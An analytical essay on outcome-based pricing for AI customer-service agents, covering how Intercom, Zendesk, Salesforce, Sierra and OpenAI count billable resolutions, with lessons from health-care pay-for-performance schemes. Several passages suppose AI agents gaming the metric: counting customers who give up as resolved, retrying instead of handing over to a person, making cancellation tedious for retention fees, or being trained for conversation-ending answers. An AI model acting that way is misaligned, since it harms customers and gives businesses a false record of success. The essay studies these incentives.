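*Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) sets out Intercom's rules for charging shops that use Fin. If the customer writes "that helped", Intercom records a confirmed resolution and charges the shop $0.99. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom records an assumed resolution and charges the same. When a shop uses Fin inside another company's support software, 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer counts as an assumed resolution. Intercom normally doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person. It also doesn't charge if the customer leaves after Fin has only asked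 which model they own, because Fin hasn't given an answer yet.

Intercom charges at most once per conversation, and it removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. The charge stays if the customer instead phones the shop or opens a new chat. If Fin answers the new chat too, the shop could pay twice for one broken coffee machine.

Some shops have Fin collect details before it passes a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person and then stops answering Fin's questions, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This is hard to reconcile with its promise, on the same page, not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human.

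Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, adds a check: once a customer has been silent for 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved the request satisfactorily. The business pays for conversations that pass, which Zendesk calls "verified resolutions". Those that fail, called "contained resolutions", are free, as are conversations that a human has to finish. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* puts the price of a verified resolution at roughly $1.20 to $1.50 for businesses that commit to a volume in advance.

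Zendesk's May 2026 announcement mostly changed its reporting, although The Next Web presents the free tiers as a change made that month. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) tells customers that they will "continue" to pay only for verified resolutions, and the older rules in its *About automated resolutions for AI agents* already included a language-model check. The automated resolution rate on a shop's dashboard now includes contained resolutions. If 500 of 1,000 conversations pass the check and another 150 end in silence but fail it, the reported rate rises from 50% to 65% without any improvement in the agent, and the shop still pays for 500.

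Sierra has no standard definition of an outcome. It agrees criteria with each customer in advance, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, and an outcome might be a resolved conversation, a cancellation the agent prevented or an additional sale. Unresolved and escalated conversations are free "in most cases". For simple work such as directing callers to the right department, Sierra may charge per conversation, whatever the result.

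### Paying for failures

Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved anything. The Next Web describes the billable unit as a 24-hour session. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate software contracts, found that Salesforce's public pages don't explain where one session ends and the next begins.

In May 2025, Salesforce introduced a second option, at $0.10 per action (Salesforce, 2025). It charges for each action, such as looking up an order or updating a customer's record, even if the action fails. Since July 2026, Salesforce has also sold a ready-made Help Agent at $2 per resolution. Mansfield, who works for another firm of contract negotiators, notes that buyers who prepay must buy at least 1,000 resolutions.

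The terms lead to very different bills for the coffee machine. The table assumes that Salesforce's agent needs two actions to answer.

| What the customer does | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce, per conversation | Salesforce, per action | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer worked | $0.99 | $1.20–1.50 if it passes the check | $2 | $0.20 | $2 |
| Leaves silently with a working machine | $0.99 | $1.20–1.50 if it passes the check | $2 | $0.20 | Probably $2 |
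| Leaves silently with a broken machine | $0.99 | Free only if it fails the check | $2 | $0.20 | Unclear |
| Asks for a person | Usually free | Free | $2 | $0.20 | Free |

Paying only for successes isn't necessarily cheaper. In an example from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, answering a customer who asks where an order is takes two actions and costs $0.20. Salesforce reports that Agentforce resolves 70% of inquiries on the company's own help site. At that success rate, a shop would pay about $0.29 per success under per-action pricing, $2.86 under per-conversation pricing and $2 under Help Agent's per-success pricing. On these charges alone, Help Agent would be cheaper than per-action pricing only if the agent failed more than 90% of the time. Per-action customers do pay extra for some data and processing that Help Agent includes, so the real gap is smaller.

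Small shops may not pay purely by result. When used outside Intercom's own software, Fin has a base plan of $49 a month that includes 50 resolutions. A shop with only five resolutions still pays $49, or $9.80 per resolution.

### Customers who give up

When a customer stops replying after the AI answers, the record may not show whether the problem was solved or the customer gave up. Intercom confirms on its help page that it charges when a frustrated customer leaves, and it advises shops to set rules that send frustrated customers to a person sooner. O'Reilly has acknowledged that Intercom relies on "basic rules" to decide whether a resolution was successful, and expects AI to take over that judgment.

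Zendesk's check is an improvement, but it can only use the conversation. A language model can detect that an answer about delivery times doesn't help someone with a broken coffee machine, but it will have much more trouble detecting that clear, confident instructions are for the wrong machine. According to TechRadar, Zendesk describes the verification as independent, but Zendesk owns the model that does it and earns money each time a conversation passes. That is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that the check is lenient.

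Some buyers have checked their own records and disputed the count of resolutions. In May 2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer's post (bosbeest, 2025), described four weeks in which Fin took part in 40 support requests and marked 16 as resolved. The customer judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of the 16, which leaves seven resolutions, or 17.5% of the requests, where Intercom reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently an arithmetic mistake.) At list price, the shop would have paid $15.84, or $2.26 per solved problem. This is one small sample from an unhappy customer, so it doesn't show how often Fin's count is wrong in general. A year earlier, a Zendesk customer had made a similar complaint about users who "just left", in Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*

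Under Zendesk's older rules, silence could be even weaker evidence that a customer's problem was solved. Zendesk could count an automatic reply as a resolution if neither the customer nor the shop's staff had written anything for 72 hours. A reply could therefore qualify while the customer was still waiting for a support team that was three days behind. Zendesk stopped charging for these replies in May 2026.

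Buyers can also game the count. At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom told customers that it wouldn't charge for a conversation if the shop's staff replied after Fin. It withdrew this promise about two weeks later, saying that it had described its billing incorrectly. Bosbeest pointed out that the promise had been on a huge slide beside the chief product officer, and suspected that someone in management feared abuse. Intercom didn't give that reason, but a shop could have avoided every fee by having staff send "Anything else?" after each of Fin's answers. The current rule prevents this, but honest shops may have to pay for a resolution even when their own staff had to step in.

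### Another attempt or a person?

Suppose the customer with the coffee machine replies, "Still nothing." The agent can suggest something else or pass the conversation to one of the shop's staff, who would solve the problem in $5 worth of working time. If the agent tries again, there is a 10% chance that its suggestion works and a 30% chance that the customer gives up without replying. Otherwise the customer asks for a person. The attempt costs the provider $0.05 in computing, and the provider collects $0.99 if the suggestion works or the customer gives up. All these numbers are invented except the $0.99 fee.

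The provider's expected profit from another attempt is

(0.10 + 0.30) × $0.99 − $0.05 = $0.35.

The assistant earns nothing from handing a customer over to a person, so it does better by trying again. Trying again also saves an average of $2 in staff time per customer, because 40% of customers never reach a person. But it is clearly the wrong choice, because 30% of customers are left with a useless $80 machine, an average loss of $24 per customer.

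More generally, call the chance of success q, the chance that the customer gives up g, the fee f, the cost of computing c, the cost of a human reply H, and the customer's loss from giving up L. The provider gains from another attempt if

(q + g) × f > c.

For the provider, the shop and the customer together, it is worthwhile only if

(q + g) × H > g × L + c.

This ignores the time the customer wastes on a failed attempt. With the numbers above, the fee favours the wrong choice whenever a working machine is worth more than $6.50 to the customer. If nobody ever gave up, g would be zero, and any attempt profitable for the provider would also be worthwhile overall, because a human reply costs more than the fee.

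The shop may not object to the wrong choice, because it saves $2 in staff time and pays about $0.40 in fees. That leaves it $1.60 ahead unless each customer who gives up costs it more than about $5.35 in future profit. A shop that expects repeat customers will probably lose more than that, but one that sells something people buy only once may not.

The incentive could affect Fin's settings, because Intercom's staff decide how readily Fin detects frustration and hands a conversation over. O'Reilly says the whole company is focused on raising resolution rates because of the fee, and a less sensitive setting could raise the recorded rate without helping anyone. There is no evidence that Intercom has chosen its settings for this reason.

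### What the checks can do

Intercom's refund for customers who return reduces the provider's gain in the example, but the provider would still choose to make another attempt. If half of the people who give up later return to the same conversation, the expected profit from that attempt falls from 35 to 20 cents. Even if the provider cancelled the fee every time someone gave up, it would expect a profit of 5 cents. It would earn nothing from customers who give up, but it wouldn't compensate them for their losses either, so a 10% chance of earning $0.99 would still justify spending 5 cents on computing.

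Paying for a good handoff can change whether it is more profitable for the AI to try again or involve a person. Intercom originally charged only for resolutions, but it now charges for a wider set of "outcomes". One is a "Procedure handoff", in which Fin follows steps written by the shop and then passes the conversation to a person or another automated process. For a broken coffee machine, Fin might collect the serial number and a photograph before contacting the repair team. Intercom justified the new charge by saying that it was not being paid for the time Fin saved support staff in such cases. If a handoff were certain to bring in $0.99, the provider in the example would earn more by involving a person than by trying again.

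This solution has its own counting problem, because the charge for a handover can depend on where the shop wrote the instruction. A shop pays $0.99 if the instruction to hand over to a person is in a Procedure, but nothing if a similar instruction is in its general escalation rules. Intercom therefore has a reason to encourage Procedures that end with a handover. Zendesk doesn't charge when its agent does some of the work before a human takes over.

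Satisfaction scores can help because people sometimes say they are unhappy before they leave. Salesforce promises not to charge for Help Agent if a customer "walks away unhappy", but its more detailed terms mention only negative feedback and requests for a person, and a customer who leaves silently gives neither. Bill Staikos, a consultant quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, asks who decides whether a request is resolved in such cases. A shop could survey everyone, but people who have given up on a chat may well ignore the survey.

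Audits are more promising. Intercom lets shops read each conversation they paid for, and in May 2026 Zendesk added a table of the individual requests it counts (Zendesk, 2026). A shop with 10,000 resolutions a month pays Intercom $9,900 at list price. If a fifth of those resolutions are false, the shop wastes $1,980 a month, enough to justify having someone phone a sample of the customers who stopped replying. Reading the conversations would be cheaper, but it wouldn't show whether those customers' problems were fixed.

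An audit is most useful if the contract specifies what happens when the parties disagree. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions and asks who will audit the results. Mansfield advises buyers to define a resolution in the order form and to include verification reports and a way to resolve disputes. A large bank can probably negotiate these terms, but a small shop on a standard plan has to accept the provider's count or leave.

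The prospect of losing the client may be the strongest check. In the example, the provider would hand over to a person if each customer who gave up cost it more than about $1.15 in expected future business. In Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026), Intercom describes Rocket Money, a client with more than 60,000 support conversations a month. Fin resolves 68% of them at $0.99 each, which is worth about $485,000 a year to Intercom, so Intercom would be foolish to risk the contract for a few thousand false resolutions. But this check works only if Rocket Money can tell false resolutions from real ones. Intercom also writes that it measures every failure in lost revenue, but it loses no revenue on a failure that it has recorded as an assumed resolution.

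The evidence on overall quality is weak. The 68% and 70% resolution rates come from companies selling the agents, and the complaints come from customers annoyed enough to post them. No public, independent study seems to compare the resolutions these companies charge for with the problems their agents solve. Still, outcome-based pricing has lasted commercially. Intercom, Zendesk and Sierra still charge by result, and Salesforce has moved towards doing so while keeping its other pricing options.

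### OpenAI's contracts

On 30 August 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI does the job. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that the report cited a single source familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the offer covers selected large accounts, and the report's example was a customer-support request that the AI handles from start to finish. OpenAI had not announced the contracts.

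The customers, prices and terms of OpenAI's outcome-based contracts are unknown. The incentives depend heavily on who decides whether a job is complete and whether customers also pay a minimum fee. A contract with a large fixed fee and a small bonus for results would give OpenAI much the same incentives as a subscription. There is also no public evidence on whether the contracts have changed how OpenAI's models behave.

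Outcome-based contracts at OpenAI could matter more than similar contracts at a company that rents its model from someone else, because OpenAI trains its own models and could respond to a fee for results by changing the model as well as the software around it. Intercom can do this too, since Fin runs on Apex, a model Intercom built for customer support. Either company has a reason to train for real solutions if the fee depends on a good measure of success, but if a customer's silence counts as success, it has a reason to train for answers that end the conversation.

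### Why customer service?

Gupta found public outcome-based prices only in customer service, and explains that a resolution there is observable, attributable and contractible, meaning that both sides can see it, agree that the agent caused it and write it into a contract. The coffee machine example suggests that resolutions are less observable than Gupta says, because both sides can see only that the customer stopped writing.

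Other features of customer service also make outcome-based pricing easier. A conversation usually ends within days, and a business has thousands of them, so the provider can average its costs over easy and hard requests. Businesses also know roughly what a human reply costs. O'Reilly says buyers compare Fin's price with that figure, which gives the two sides a starting point for setting a price.

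Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing*, which reviews the company's first eighteen months of advocating outcome-based pricing, concludes that the model works only if the software acts largely on its own and clearly causes the result. Otherwise the two sides end up in "an endless debate". The examples outside customer support are a completed mortgage application, a processed insurance claim, a retained subscriber and a larger shopping basket. Intercom similarly charges $9.99 for finding a promising sales prospect. In each case, payment depends on an event that the business already records and can value.

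The AI's contribution to some of these events is harder to establish. Suppose 100 people who start to cancel a subscription talk to an AI agent, and 40 of them stay. If 25 of those 40 would have stayed anyway, the agent retained only 15. At a fee of $10 per retained subscriber, the business pays $400, or about $27 for each person who stayed because of the agent. To find this out, the business would have to let some people go through the cancellation process without talking to the agent and compare how many stay in each group.

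Salesforce also negotiates custom contracts that tie payment to higher revenue or lower costs, according to PYMNTS. These results are closer to what a business wants, but they depend on much more than the software. Stripe, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that a sale might come from a marketing campaign or the time of year. Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* adds that assigning credit gets harder when a task runs through several companies' systems.

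Software companies expect outcome-based pricing to spread anyway. Bratton's *ServiceNow and FedEx Reflect the Great AI Pricing Divide* reports a survey of 230 business software companies, of which 5% now charge for AI mainly by outcome and 31% expect to by mid-2029. It also reports that HubSpot and Adobe have started charging for some AI tools by completed task. Completing a task may be much easier than producing a result the customer values, so the survey's figures could include quite different kinds of contract.

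### The person in the conversation

In all these contracts, a business pays for the agent, and the person talking to it is the business's customer. Their interests often coincide, since a shop that wants repeat business also wants the coffee machine it sold to work. But if a customer who is owed a refund gives up, the shop saves the refund and the cost of a human reply. Neither the shop nor the provider then has an immediate financial reason to correct the record.

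Sierra's fee for a retained subscriber makes the conflict more obvious. Someone who contacts a company to cancel has usually decided what they want. An agent can earn the fee by fixing the problem that made them want to leave or by offering a better price, but also by making cancellation so tedious that they give up. The business pays the same in each case and may be happy with any of them. A fee for a larger shopping basket similarly rewards the agent for selling people more, whether or not they need it.

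A business could reduce the conflict by tying payment to what customers say a week later. The provider would then have a reason to care whether the coffee machine still works, or whether the subscriber is glad to have stayed. But the business would have to pay for the follow-up, and it might learn that some of its savings came from customers who had given up.

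## What happened when health care was paid for outcomes?

Governments have paid doctors and hospitals partly by result for more than twenty years, while businesses have bought AI customer service this way only since 2023. Patients, like users of AI assistants, often can't tell careful work from mediocre work, so payment rules can affect the quality of the care they get. Researchers have compared care before and after payment rules changed, a comparison nobody has yet made for AI assistants.

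### Three ways to pay a doctor

Suppose a 68-year-old patient has a systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) of 160. Under fee-for-service, the doctor charges for each visit and test, much as an AI provider with metered pricing charges for each token. If a visit brings in $100 and costs $60 to provide, each extra visit earns the doctor $40, whether or not the patient's blood pressure falls.

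Under capitation, the closest equivalent of a flat subscription, the doctor receives a fixed sum per patient, perhaps $400 a year, so an extra check-up that costs $60 to provide brings in no more money. Value-based payment, the counterpart of outcome-based pricing, ties income to a recorded result, such as a reading below 150 at the end of the year. It usually supplements fees or capitation, which still provide most of a doctor's income.

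The best evidence on capitation comes from a randomized experiment in Seattle. In *A Controlled Trial of the Effect of a Prepaid Group Practice on Use of Services*, Manning and colleagues (1984) assigned 1,580 people to free care from either fee-for-service doctors or a cooperative that received a fixed sum per member. The cooperative's patients saw doctors about as often but went into hospital about 40% less, and their care cost about 25% less.

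A companion study by Ware and colleagues (1986) found little sign that this harmed the average patient. But low-income people who were already ill when they joined the cooperative reported more days in bed and more serious symptoms than similar people with free fee-for-service care. If AI subscriptions work the same way, a provider's cost-cutting would do little harm to most users but could do a lot to those with the hardest problems. It is far from certain that they do, since the experiment involved a single cooperative more than forty years ago.

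### Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework

In April 2004, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, the National Health Service began paying general practices across the United Kingdom for their scores on more than 150 indicators, such as the share of patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading was 150/90 or lower. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies, reports that the framework originally supplied 20–25% of a practice's income. Practices are typically small businesses owned by their doctors, so the payments directly affected the doctors' own income.

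Recorded care was already improving before 2004, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count all later progress as an effect of the payments. Ho and colleagues therefore extended each indicator's earlier trend and measured how far actual performance differed from it. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

| Type of indicator | One year after payments began | Three years after payments began | Three years after payments ended |
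|---|---|---|---|
| All rewarded indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and immunisation | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 | – |

After one year, 74 of 83 rewarded indicators were above trend, but after three years only 40 of 72 were. The payments most improved the tasks that a practice could organise and record, and had much less effect on patients' blood pressure.

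*Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell et al., 2009) found a similar plateau in the records of 42 practices. At first, the rate of improvement increased for asthma and diabetes care but not for heart disease care. By 2007, progress had slowed for all three. Patients also became less likely to see the same doctor each time.

Quality may have plateaued because many practices had little room left to improve. The gains were much smaller where performance had been high before the payments, and some of the earlier trends would have passed 100% within three years, though the review left those cases out of its three-year estimates. Quality also might not have kept rising at the old rate without the payments. The true effect after three years could therefore be larger than 0.7 points, but it is hard to argue that it was large for the outcomes patients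 care about.

#### Unrewarded and excluded patients

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that doctors will neglect work that doesn't pay. Modest evidence supports this. Doran and colleagues (2011) tracked 19 unrewarded indicators, which were on trend after one year but a median of 1.9 points below it after three. For simple tasks, the shortfall was 4.3 points. Staff in several interview studies thought they were giving less attention to unrewarded care and to patients' own concerns. In a few cases unrewarded care improved instead, such as when practices gave more smoking advice to groups for whom it earned them nothing.

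Practices could leave a patient out of the calculation, for instance if the patient refused treatment, ignored repeated invitations or was too frail. Without this rule, a doctor could lose money by respecting a refusal. But the rule also lets practices raise their scores. If 70 of 100 patients meet a target and the practice excludes ten who don't, its score rises from 70% to 78%.

*Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran et al., 2008) found that the typical practice excluded 5.3% of patients. Exclusions were more common for treatments and outcome targets than for routine checks. One would expect this pattern if doctors were gaming the targets, but also if they were honest, since far more patients have a good reason to avoid a drug than to avoid a blood pressure check.

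The blood pressure readings are more suspicious. Those that counted towards payment were at the payment target, and were systematically lower than readings taken at other times of year. A doctor who sees 152 can sensibly wait five minutes and measure again, but repeating only the readings above 150 will make patients' blood pressure look better controlled than it is.

#### Did patients live longer?

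Hospital admissions for conditions covered by the framework fell relative to unrelated admissions, by 2.7% in the first year and 7.7% by the third. Other government programmes were also intended to prevent these admissions, so they probably caused some of the fall.

Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared deaths in the UK with those in a weighted combination of other rich countries. For the conditions the framework targeted, they estimated 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, with a confidence interval from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more. A small benefit is quite possible, but they couldn't distinguish it from no effect.

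#### After the payments stopped

In 2014, England stopped paying doctors for their performance on some quality indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin et al., 2018) examined 12 of these indicators and found that recorded performance fell immediately on all of them. The drop was 62 percentage points for giving lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure, which doctors have to note down by hand, and 11 points for controlling cholesterol in heart patients.

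Much of the fall in recorded advice probably came from doctors who still gave some advice but stopped recording it. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so the drop in cholesterol control is harder to explain as a change in record-keeping. At least some care therefore seems to have got worse.

Scotland dropped the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept most of it, which gives a better comparison. According to *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, recorded quality in Scotland fell relative to England on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three. Flu immunisation changed little, but blood pressure control fell. That fall may partly reflect missing records rather than worse care, because the scheme counts a missing reading as a failure.

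An experiment in Tower Hamlets, in east London, suggests that doctors didn't value the indicators highly. Local commissioners let practices leave the framework without losing money if they joined a scheme that promoted more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of 36 practices left. Recorded performance fell slightly, but that is a poor test of the decision because the new scheme was meant to improve things the old indicators didn't record.

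This history is worrying for AI contracts because so much of the effect was in what providers recorded. A provider that controls the record can change what it writes down faster than it can change its work. A weak design is hard to blame for the British results, because practices were judged by indicators that doctors widely accepted, with more money attached than in most other countries.

### Penalties for patients who come back

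Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, traditionally pays a hospital again if a patient returns. A hospital that discharged someone too early could therefore earn more than one that got the treatment right. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in the 2010 health reform to change that.

Medicare began penalizing hospitals for excess readmissions on 1 October 2012, initially for patients with heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. It counts any admission within 30 days of discharge, to any hospital, and compares each hospital's rate with the national average for similar hospitals. According to *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions*, a hospital with too many readmissions could lose up to 1% of its Medicare payments in the first year. The maximum later rose to 3%, or $3 million for a hospital that receives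 $100 million from Medicare. The first penalties used claims from July 2008 to June 2011, so hospitals were penalized partly for readmissions that happened before the law passed.

At first the programme looked like a clear success. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) reported that readmission rates for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while rates for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. The fastest decline came soon after the law passed, before any hospital had paid a penalty.

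Hospitals could also have avoided readmissions by keeping returning patients under observation, which counts as outpatient care even overnight. Observation stays for the targeted conditions rose from 2.6% to 4.7%, an increase more than half as large as the fall in readmissions. However, Zuckerman and colleagues found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions didn't tend to have larger increases in observation stays. These stays also increased almost as much for conditions without a penalty.

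#### Sicker on paper

The way hospitals record diagnoses is a bigger problem for the claim of success. Medicare adjusts for how ill a hospital's patients are, using the diagnoses that the hospital records. Suppose 20 of 100 patients return to the hospital, and Medicare expected 20 based on their diagnoses, so the hospital is average. If staff record more of the patients' other illnesses and the expected number rises to 25, the hospital looks 20% better than average, although the same 20 patients came back.

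Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) attributed nearly two thirds of the improvement in readmissions for targeted conditions to patients who looked sicker in the records. Around the time the programme started, a new electronic standard let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim, which could make patients look sicker without any manipulation. In *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, Ody and colleagues (2019) found that allowing for this change reduced the apparent decline by 48%.

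They also pointed out that the targeted conditions had started with higher readmission rates, and so had more room to fall. After adjusting for that too, they couldn't distinguish the decline for targeted conditions from the decline in comparison groups. In their view, either the programme did nothing, or it reduced readmissions across the whole system by about half as much as earlier studies had reported. The second is plausible, because a hospital that starts telephoning heart patients after discharge may well telephone everyone. But it is hard to prove, because there would be no unaffected patients to compare with.

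#### The dispute over deaths

A hospital could improve its readmission score by discouraging patients from returning, even if this harmed them, because a patient who dies at home isn't counted as a readmission. Similarly, an AI agent's vendor can collect a fee when a customer gives up and stops writing.

Wadhera and colleagues (2018) looked for such harm in about eight million Medicare hospital stays. The death rate within 30 days of discharge for heart failure rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the law, by 0.49 points after it passed, and by a further 0.52 points after the penalties began. The death rate after pneumonia also increased, but the rate after heart attacks didn't. Most of the increase was among patients who had not gone back to hospital, the group in which harm from the programme would be expected.

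*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* also used Medicare data but reached a more reassuring conclusion. It too found that deaths after discharge for heart failure were rising, but before the announcement they were already rising by 0.004 percentage points a month, and that rate didn't change significantly when the law passed or when the penalties began. For heart attacks, readmissions started to fall in 2010 without any period of rising mortality.

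So the disagreement is mostly about whether an existing rise got steeper. The result also depends heavily on whether deaths are counted from admission or from discharge. Before the programme, in-hospital deaths from heart failure were falling by 0.014 points a month, faster than deaths after discharge were rising. If hospitals were sending dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, some deaths would move from one count to the other without more patients dying. Wadhera and colleagues' own data partly support this explanation, because deaths within 45 days of admission did not increase relative to trend.

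Other researchers still worry that the penalties endanger patients. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* cites a study by de Lancer Julnes and Choi of 124,287 heart failure records, in which readmissions fell but risk-adjusted mortality rose during the penalty phase. The study was observational, so mortality might have risen even without the penalties.

The claim that the penalties killed people is unproven, and the 45-day result is evidence against it. But the programme gave hospitals credit when a patient died outside hospital without being readmitted first, and researchers spent years arguing over national data to work out whether this mattered. Counting these deaths as failures would have been a much simpler precaution. The equivalent for AI would be to count a customer who disappears as a failure until someone checks what happened.

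### Accountable care organisations

An accountable care organisation, or ACO, is a group of doctors, hospitals and other providers that takes responsibility for the cost and quality of its patients' care. Medicare usually still pays each provider for each service, but it also sets a yearly spending benchmark for the group. Suppose the benchmark is $12,000 per patient, and an ACO with 10,000 patients spends $11,500 per patient. It has saved $5 million. If it meets the quality standard and its share of the savings is half, it receives $2.5 million.

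This arrangement is less vulnerable to some of the problems above, because the measure is total spending. An ACO can't keep the cost of a readmission out of the total by relabelling it as observation, since Medicare pays for that too. But as under capitation, the ACO has a reason to withhold useful care, which the quality standard is meant to prevent.

The latest official results are the best so far. *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the main programme, the Medicare Shared Savings Program, saved $7.4 billion against its benchmarks in 2025, almost $1 billion more than the year before. Medicare kept a little over $2.5 billion of that. The ACOs earned $4.9 billion, and 80% of them received a payment, according to *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved more than $2.5 billion in 2025* (The Priority Review, 2026). The programme had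 11.2 million patients that year, so the gross saving was about $660 per patient, of which Medicare kept roughly $225.

A benchmark is an estimate of what Medicare would otherwise have spent, and the estimate could be wrong. Participation is voluntary, so groups that expect to beat their benchmarks are more likely to join and to stay. The *2026 Shared Savings Program Fast Facts*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, reports that 24% of this year's ACOs have contracts under which they share savings but not losses. If such an ACO's costs vary randomly by 3% around the benchmark, it will sometimes collect a bonus without having done anything to reduce spending, and it will owe nothing when its costs exceed the benchmark.

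Benchmarks can also hide real savings. McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Medicare Spending after 3 Years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, compared ACO patients with similar patients nearby. They estimated that ACOs run by groups of physicians saved Medicare $256 million in 2015 after bonuses. The programme as a whole was still losing money that year, according to the official accounts. ACOs that included hospitals saved less, and their bonuses offset those savings. This makes sense because hospitals, unlike independent doctors, lose income when they prevent admissions.

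Much of the benefit can go to the organisations, as it did in ACO REACH, a separate and riskier version that ends this month. ACO REACH generated about $2.5 billion in gross savings in 2024, according to CMS, but Medicare's share was $988 million (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Soon-to-expire ACO REACH generates more savings for Medicare*).

The evidence on quality is more limited. CMS's *Performance Year 2024 Financial and Quality Results* (2025) reports that, in every survey since 2019, patients in ACOs rated their access to timely appointments and information higher than patients of comparable groups did. Every ACO met Medicare's quality reporting requirements in 2025, but meeting them mostly means submitting data.

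*Use of Evidence-Based Practices for Care Management Among Medicare Accountable Care Organizations* (D'Aunno, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of ACOs. About 74% usually or almost always telephoned patients within 72 hours of discharge from hospital. Far fewer had a comprehensive approach to long-term illness. A telephone call can prevent an expensive readmission within the month, while better diabetes care may take a decade to save money, and by then the patient may have another doctor.

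### When a fixed fee depends on the diagnosis

More than half of people on Medicare now get their coverage through Medicare Advantage, which pays a private insurer a fixed monthly sum per member. Paying the same sum for everyone would reward insurers for attracting healthy people, so Medicare pays more for members with more recorded illnesses. This reduces the incentive to attract healthy people, but it also lets insurers raise their income by finding and recording more diagnoses.

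Suppose Medicare pays $12,000 a year for an average member, and recording a heart condition raises the payment by 20%. If a nurse's home visit costs $400 and the nurse finds the condition in half of visits, the insurer spends an average of $800 to gain $2,400 for each diagnosis. It makes that profit even if it never treats anyone for the condition. On some visits, the nurse will find serious illness that a doctor had missed, and those members may benefit a great deal.

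Data on insurers' members alone make it difficult to tell whether those members are sicker or just have more of their illnesses recorded. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by studying whole local markets. When more people in an area moved into private plans, the average risk score (a measure of recorded illness) of everyone on Medicare there rose, although the population was much the same. They estimated that a private plan raises a person's risk score by 6 to 16% compared with traditional Medicare.

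The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that Medicare would pay private plans $84 billion more that year than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributed about $40 billion of this to plans recording more diagnoses for similar patients, and the rest to plans attracting people who cost less to treat than their diagnoses implied. In 2024, the health department's inspector general identified $7.5 billion in payments for 2023 that were based on diagnoses found only in health assessments and related chart reviews, with no record of any other visit, test or treatment for those conditions.

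An AI provider would face the same temptation if it charged fixed fees, with higher fees for harder requests, and decided which requests were hard. Separate prices for hard cases reduce the incentive to turn them away, but someone with no stake in the classification has to make it.

### ACCESS, a test with AI in it

On 5 July 2026, Medicare started a ten-year experiment called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). Organisations that use technology to treat long-term illness receive full payment only if enough of their patients reach health targets. Participation is voluntary for organisations and patients. CMS (2025) justified the model by arguing that payment had not kept pace with technology-enabled care.

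Fee-for-service suits this kind of care badly because an app that checks a patient's blood pressure every day and adjusts its advice has no visits to bill for. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* mentions exercise therapy guided by AI under a physiotherapist's supervision, and AI that helps clinicians with notes, planning and monitoring. In some services the software delivers the treatment and a clinician oversees it. Every participant needs a physician responsible for the care.

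CMS doesn't pay extra for using AI, but its fees are so low that providers would find it hard to manage without some automation, as the payment for the patient with a blood pressure of 160 shows.

#### How the payment works

That patient would probably join the track for early heart, kidney and metabolic problems. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum payment at $360 for the first year and $180 for a follow-on year. In the first year, Medicare pays 80%, or $288, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it. Medicare pays $24 a month until it has paid $144, and withholds the other $144 until the year ends.

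The organisation can earn the full withheld amount if at least 50% of its patients complete the year and meet all their targets. Otherwise, CMS reduces the payment. CMS can also make a second deduction if patients get too much of the same kind of care from other Medicare providers, a sensible protection against paying twice for one result.

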